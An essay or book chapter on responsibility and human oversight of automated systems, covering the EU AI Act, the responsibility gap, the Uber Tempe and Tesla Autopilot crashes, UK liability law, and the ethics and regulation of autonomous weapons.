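The duties to let people reverse an output or stop the system are the easiest to meet, because they mainly require a button and permission to press it. The other duties depend much more on human psychology. People can learn a system's general limits, but the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment mostly failed to notice when the system was wrong about a particular patient. Awareness of automation bias is easy to teach but hard to test, and the results from the doctors with 20 hours of training suggest that it doesn't prevent the bias.

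In-Mind calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve", because it relies on oversight mainly to reduce risk, and the evidence that oversight does this is weak. That seems a little harsh. The Act also requires makers to manage risks, test for accuracy and keep logs, so it doesn't rely on the overseer alone, and a law that mentions automation bias at all is ahead of most. A more serious weakness is that Article 14 sets no measure of success. A hospital could comply by appointing a trained doctor with full authority to overrule its software, even if that doctor introduced more errors than they corrected.

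Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This protects innocent people well against false matches, but it doesn't help when the system misses a match, because the reviewers only check the matches it reports.

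## Who is responsible, and whether some decisions must stay human

A person who checks a machine's output may do little to improve it, yet still take the blame when it causes harm. Whether that is fair depends on what "responsible" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

People cause a harm if it would not have happened without them. A driver whose brakes fail without warning can cause a crash without being at fault. People are to blame only if they knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently. They may owe compensation even if they are not to blame. In many places, for example, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. They may also have to explain what happened and what they will change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect such an explanation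 when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to say who is responsible.

### The responsibility gap

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from a programmer who turned to philosophy. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for something they couldn't control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
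2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine. The operator is responsible while it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so its maker can't predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, knows more than its operator, or is meant for places that have no expert.
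5. Some harms will therefore occur that nobody had enough control over to be responsible for.

Matthias gives the example of a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias doesn't expect people to give up such machines, so moral and legal rules have to address the responsibility gap.

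The third premise fits driverless taxis badly. Waymo tests its software and releases it in versions, so unlike the maker of the galloping pet, it knows what it is putting on the road. It can't predict every choice a car will make, but it can estimate how often those choices will hurt someone. Matthias rejects this kind of reply in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but a guarantee is too much to ask. A drug company can't know which patient will have a fatal reaction, but if it knows that about one in 100,000 will, people can reasonably ask whether it should have sold the drug and whether it warned doctors. Matthias accepts something similar in another footnote, where he says that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

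The first premise is about blame, yet Matthias applies the conclusion to legal liability too. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) also considers both moral responsibility and liability for damage by robots that learn. But the law can make people pay without proof that they had control, as it does with dog owners. In Matthias's example of a remote-controlled Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, so society shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. Society could do the same for the injured child, which would leave a gap only in blame.

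Matthias (2009) later tried to close the gap in *From coder to creator*, which proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility for machines. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias had come to think that closing it meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That is a different problem, because identifiable people are responsible but are not held to account.

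#### The argument applied to weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stronger conclusion from the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers couldn't predict this choice, and they may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets. The commander who sent the aircraft didn't order the attack and couldn't have foreseen it. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense because it can't suffer. Since none of them can be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons at all.

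The usual reply is that commanders and designers are still responsible for their choices. A commander who knows that a weapon fails to recognize one surrender in 50, and sends it where soldiers are likely to surrender, is to blame for the resulting deaths even without choosing the victims. A designer who hid that error rate is also to blame. This covers most of the cases that worry people, because an army that has tested a weapon properly will know roughly how it fails.

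It doesn't cover a failure that careful testing missed. But a guided missile can also veer into a house because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, and few people conclude that using guided missiles is always wrong. Sparrow answers that the aircraft chose its target, whereas the missile merely broke. This is the weakest point in his argument, because if the aircraft's choice is too unlike a person's to deserve blame, it is hard to see why that choice should clear the people behind the weapon of blame any more than a broken fin does.

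Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give officers a strong reason to be careful about what they deploy. It would also sometimes punish an officer for something nobody could have prevented, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

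### What happened in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

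| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it |
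| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing the road.

Uber had designed the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Vasquez was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash, so it didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The car was travelling at 39 mph when Vasquez grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

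Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), the authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a second phone. The NTSB concluded that she was distracted by her personal phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash.

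An Arizona prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability a year after the crash (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog SF, 2019).

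Responsibility was therefore divided. The criminal court dealt with blame, the settlement dealt with compensation, and the NTSB, whose rules bar it from assigning blame, explained why the crash happened. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against them losing concentration, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Fortune (2019) adds that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit had no formal safety plan.

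### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had put up with a faulty filter system for weeks. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish objects that they alone were blamed.

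Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about the overdoses only after investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

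Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, and its findings complicate the case. Vasquez had more control than a crumple zone usually has, since she was trained for the job and needed only to watch the road. Her prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". But decades of research on monitoring had shown that people do this job badly. The NTSB called long spells of looking away a typical effect of automation, and found that Uber had the means to check on its drivers and didn't use them properly. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but Elish's idea still fits the outcome, because the only person prosecutors charged had no say over the disabled brakes, the one-second delay or the missing second crew member.

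When a car has no driver, the blame may shift to other people on the road. Elish suggests that drivers who hit Google's test cars from behind may have been surprised by the cars' unusually cautious driving. IIHS later found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos less often than cars with human drivers, which weakens this example.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame differently for a crash in Key Largo on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

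McGee's own conduct was very bad. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was pressing the accelerator in a 45-mph zone, on a kind of road where Tesla told drivers not to use Autopilot. The judge still let the jury consider two possible defects: that Tesla let drivers turn Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, and that it did too little to make them pay attention. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee's car had disabled Autopilot this way 23 times in three months, including once on the fatal trip.

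In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the victims. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Tesla's part of the damages:

| Damages against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
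| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |

If the compensation is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The much larger sum is punitive damages, so compensation and blame followed different rules even within one verdict.

The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending that summer, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that wants the verdict reversed. The Chamber and three other industry groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They say the missing features the plaintiffs listed, such as camera monitoring and a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, were not standard then. They also warn that punishing a company for not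 adding more safety features will discourage it from offering any. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to about $128 million, three times the compensation.

The industry has a reasonable point that a car that brakes for every object beside the road will cause crashes of its own. But a longer lockout after a driver ignores the warnings needs no new sensor, and one of the plaintiffs' experts said it would have prevented this crash. Nobody could have predicted the stop sign in Key Largo, but the lockouts weaken any claim that Tesla could not have foreseen the danger, because the car had recorded 23 times that this driver wasn't paying attention.

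### Paying without blaming

This trial took more than six years to reach a verdict, and the plaintiffs had to prove a defect. In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first, and the victim doesn't have to show why the software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

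Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have a company that answers to the government for how it drives. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but they must take over when properly alerted to do so, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The Act reserves criminal punishment mainly for dishonesty. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

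Under these rules, Vasquez's position would depend on whether the car was authorised to drive itself. Uber's was a prototype that needed constant supervision, and a British test driver doing the same job could still face prosecution. The protection covers people who are legally allowed to stop watching the road. It would not have protected McGee either, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

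Under the British scheme, if a company has been honest and careful and its car still kills a child, the parents will get money and an explanation but may have nobody to blame. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that having nobody to blame can be a benefit, because some choices have no good option and people suffer psychologically when they are blamed for them. Doctors who have to ration ventilators may find this argument more comforting than the parents would.

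### Must some choices be human?

Many people think a machine should never decide who dies, even if someone always accepts liability for the decision and explains it. To test their reasons, consider an invented example in which 920 of every 1,000 patients survive when a machine allocates intensive-care beds, compared with 900 when doctors do. Anyone who insists that doctors allocate the beds has to justify 20 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

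#### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine that has no morality and cannot die should not have the power to decide whether people live or die. On this view, being killed by a calculation means being treated as an object, because nobody has considered that you are a person.

The dignity objection is strongest when a system selects people to kill. A driverless car doesn't aim at anyone, so a pedestrian it kills has suffered a terrible accident, not that kind of insult to their dignity. Some human killing fails the same test, since an artillery crew shelling a grid square doesn't consider its victims individually either. In the hospital case, the 20 extra patients who would die if a human decided also have dignity, and letting them die would be an odd way to protect it, even if the person deciding had thought about them.

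How an institution treats people can matter more than whether a human or a machine does the calculating. The health service told Sarah Meredith, the liver patient, that she wouldn't understand her score, but a surgeon assessing her without an algorithm could have been just as dismissive.

#### Understanding the reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that taking a life requires acting for the right reasons, and that a machine has none. They compare such a machine to a soldier who obeys every law of war but is indifferent to the lives at stake. Many people would be uneasy about sending that soldier to war, even if he never made a mistake.

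People are uneasy about letting a machine that doesn't care make these decisions, but that is a weak reason to accept more deaths. A patient would rather have a brilliant surgeon who only wants the money than a kind one who loses twice as many patients. The objection is stronger when it is about explaining decisions, because someone who understands why a patient should come first can defend the choice and notice when the usual reasons don't apply. If a machine could do both reliably, the only objection left would be that it doesn't care.

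#### Mercy

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in his sights but didn't shoot, because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. The laws of war allowed the shot. A machine that follows rules perfectly would have fired, and many people think the world is better for having soldiers who would hold their fire in such a case.

The discretion that let Orwell hold his fire also lets other soldiers take revenge, and nobody knows which happens more often. Machines could be built to hold fire more often than the law requires, but the designer would be choosing mercy in advance and for everyone.

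A doctor who bends the rules out of mercy to give the last bed to the frightened young father in front of her takes it from another patient down the corridor. This is one reason hospitals adopt rules for allocating scarce resources.

#### A right to a human decision

European data-protection law gives people a limited right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects, and usually lets them ask for a human to step in. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a reason for such a right. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. Software doesn't meet this condition because, unlike a juror, it could never become a defendant.

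In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people have a better claim to a well-calibrated machine decision than to a human one. A defendant gains little from having a human judge if that judge is biased.

The right to a human decision is easiest to defend when the person who claims it bears the risk. A patient with chest pain who knows that the machine misses fewer heart attacks should still be able to choose a doctor's diagnosis. The right is much harder to defend when it harms others. If everyone who ranked low for an intensive-care bed could have a doctor choose instead, some of the 20 extra deaths would be among people who had not asked for a doctor to decide. A right to contest the decision does less harm, because an appeals process like the one proposed for livers would let someone correct a wrong fact or report an unfair rule while the ranking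 still decided most cases.

Together, these arguments support a higher standard for systems that choose people to kill than for systems that might kill someone by accident. None of them justifies keeping humans in charge regardless of the consequences.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often say that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

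- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do and accepts that they are morally responsible for its effects.

They build on the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of control, which Matthias also cites, but reach a more hopeful conclusion than he does. A person can control a system in this sense without watching it or being able to predict each of its decisions.

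The Tempe crash shows why a person in the driver's seat isn't enough. Tracking failed because everyone involved wanted the car to avoid people, but the software couldn't respond to that reason when someone walked a bicycle across the road. Tracing was also weak, because Vasquez knew how the system worked but couldn't change its design, and the managers who could change it had no proper process for judging its risks. A Waymo with nobody inside might do better on both conditions. Its software braked for the child in Santa Monica, and named managers had approved its release. The investigators want to know whether the software also tracked the reasons for driving slowly past a school.

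The conditions are more useful for explaining failures than for judging whether a system is good enough. Every system tracks some reasons imperfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how much imperfection is acceptable. Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. A weapon that perfectly followed the wishes of a commander who wanted to massacre a village would be under that commander's control, so an army needs lawful aims as well as control.

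### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. For decades, ships have carried guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles, and drones in Ukraine can follow a target during the final approach after jamming cuts the operator's link. The moral dispute is mostly about weapons that would choose human targets.

#### Could a machine obey the laws of war better?

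In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually fight more ethically than human soldiers. He reasons that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until someone is clearly an enemy. It wouldn't act out of panic or revenge, and it could record and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that would block any planned attack unless the laws of war permit it and the mission's orders require it.

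Arkin's argument starts from strong evidence about how people behave in war. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed a fighter was diving towards them, although their ship's data showed the aircraft climbing. Arkin cites this as an example of people under stress ignoring evidence that doesn't fit what they expect.

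Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that machines couldn't tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or judge whether an attack's military value justified the likely civilian deaths. The first objection has weakened as AI has become much better at interpreting images and context. The second is harder to answer because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify. Somebody would have to choose a number, just as the makers of a driverless car have to decide how to weigh a passenger's safety against a cyclist's.

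A more lasting problem is that nobody can check Arkin's claim the way researchers checked Waymo's. No public record shows how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians per engagement, so there is no human benchmark. Armies also have strong reasons to keep their weapons' error rates secret. And unlike pedestrians, an enemy will study the weapon and change tactics to fool it, so last month's test may be a poor guide to how it performs next week.

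The machines' errors would also be correlated. One frightened soldier may fire on a man with a white flag, but if software misreads the flag, every drone running it will make the same mistake until someone notices.

More accurate weapons could also lead to more killing. Suppose that soldiers wrongly strike civilians in 5 of every 100 attacks and machines do so in 2. If machines make attacks cheaper and safer for the attacker, and an army therefore launches 400 attacks instead of 100, wrongful strikes rise from 5 to 8. Traffic could not plausibly grow enough to cancel the benefit of driverless cars, but the number of attacks in a war has no such natural limit.

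Arkin has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can meet a high standard. If a machine met that standard in tests that outsiders trusted, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and its defenders would have to argue that respecting the dignity of those killed justified the additional deaths. No army has published evidence that a machine meets the standard in such tests.

#### The position in late 2026

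No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them since 2014 under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until the convention's 2026 review conference to work out elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. No single country can block a resolution in the General Assembly, but those resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among those against.

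Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or are designed to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would need human supervision and limits on their types of target and on where and how long they operate. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would remain legal, which makes sense, because its targets are objects and waiting for a person to approve each shot could kill everyone on board. As with limits on where a driverless taxi may run, people would exercise most of their control in advance, before an attack, when they have time to think.

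American policy is looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack.

In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Extending that principle to other weapons would leave much open to interpretation, because "control" could describe an officer who studies each target for ten minutes or one who approves 50 in that time. A quick approval gives the public someone to blame but may not save any civilians. A wider agreement would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to fire looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight.
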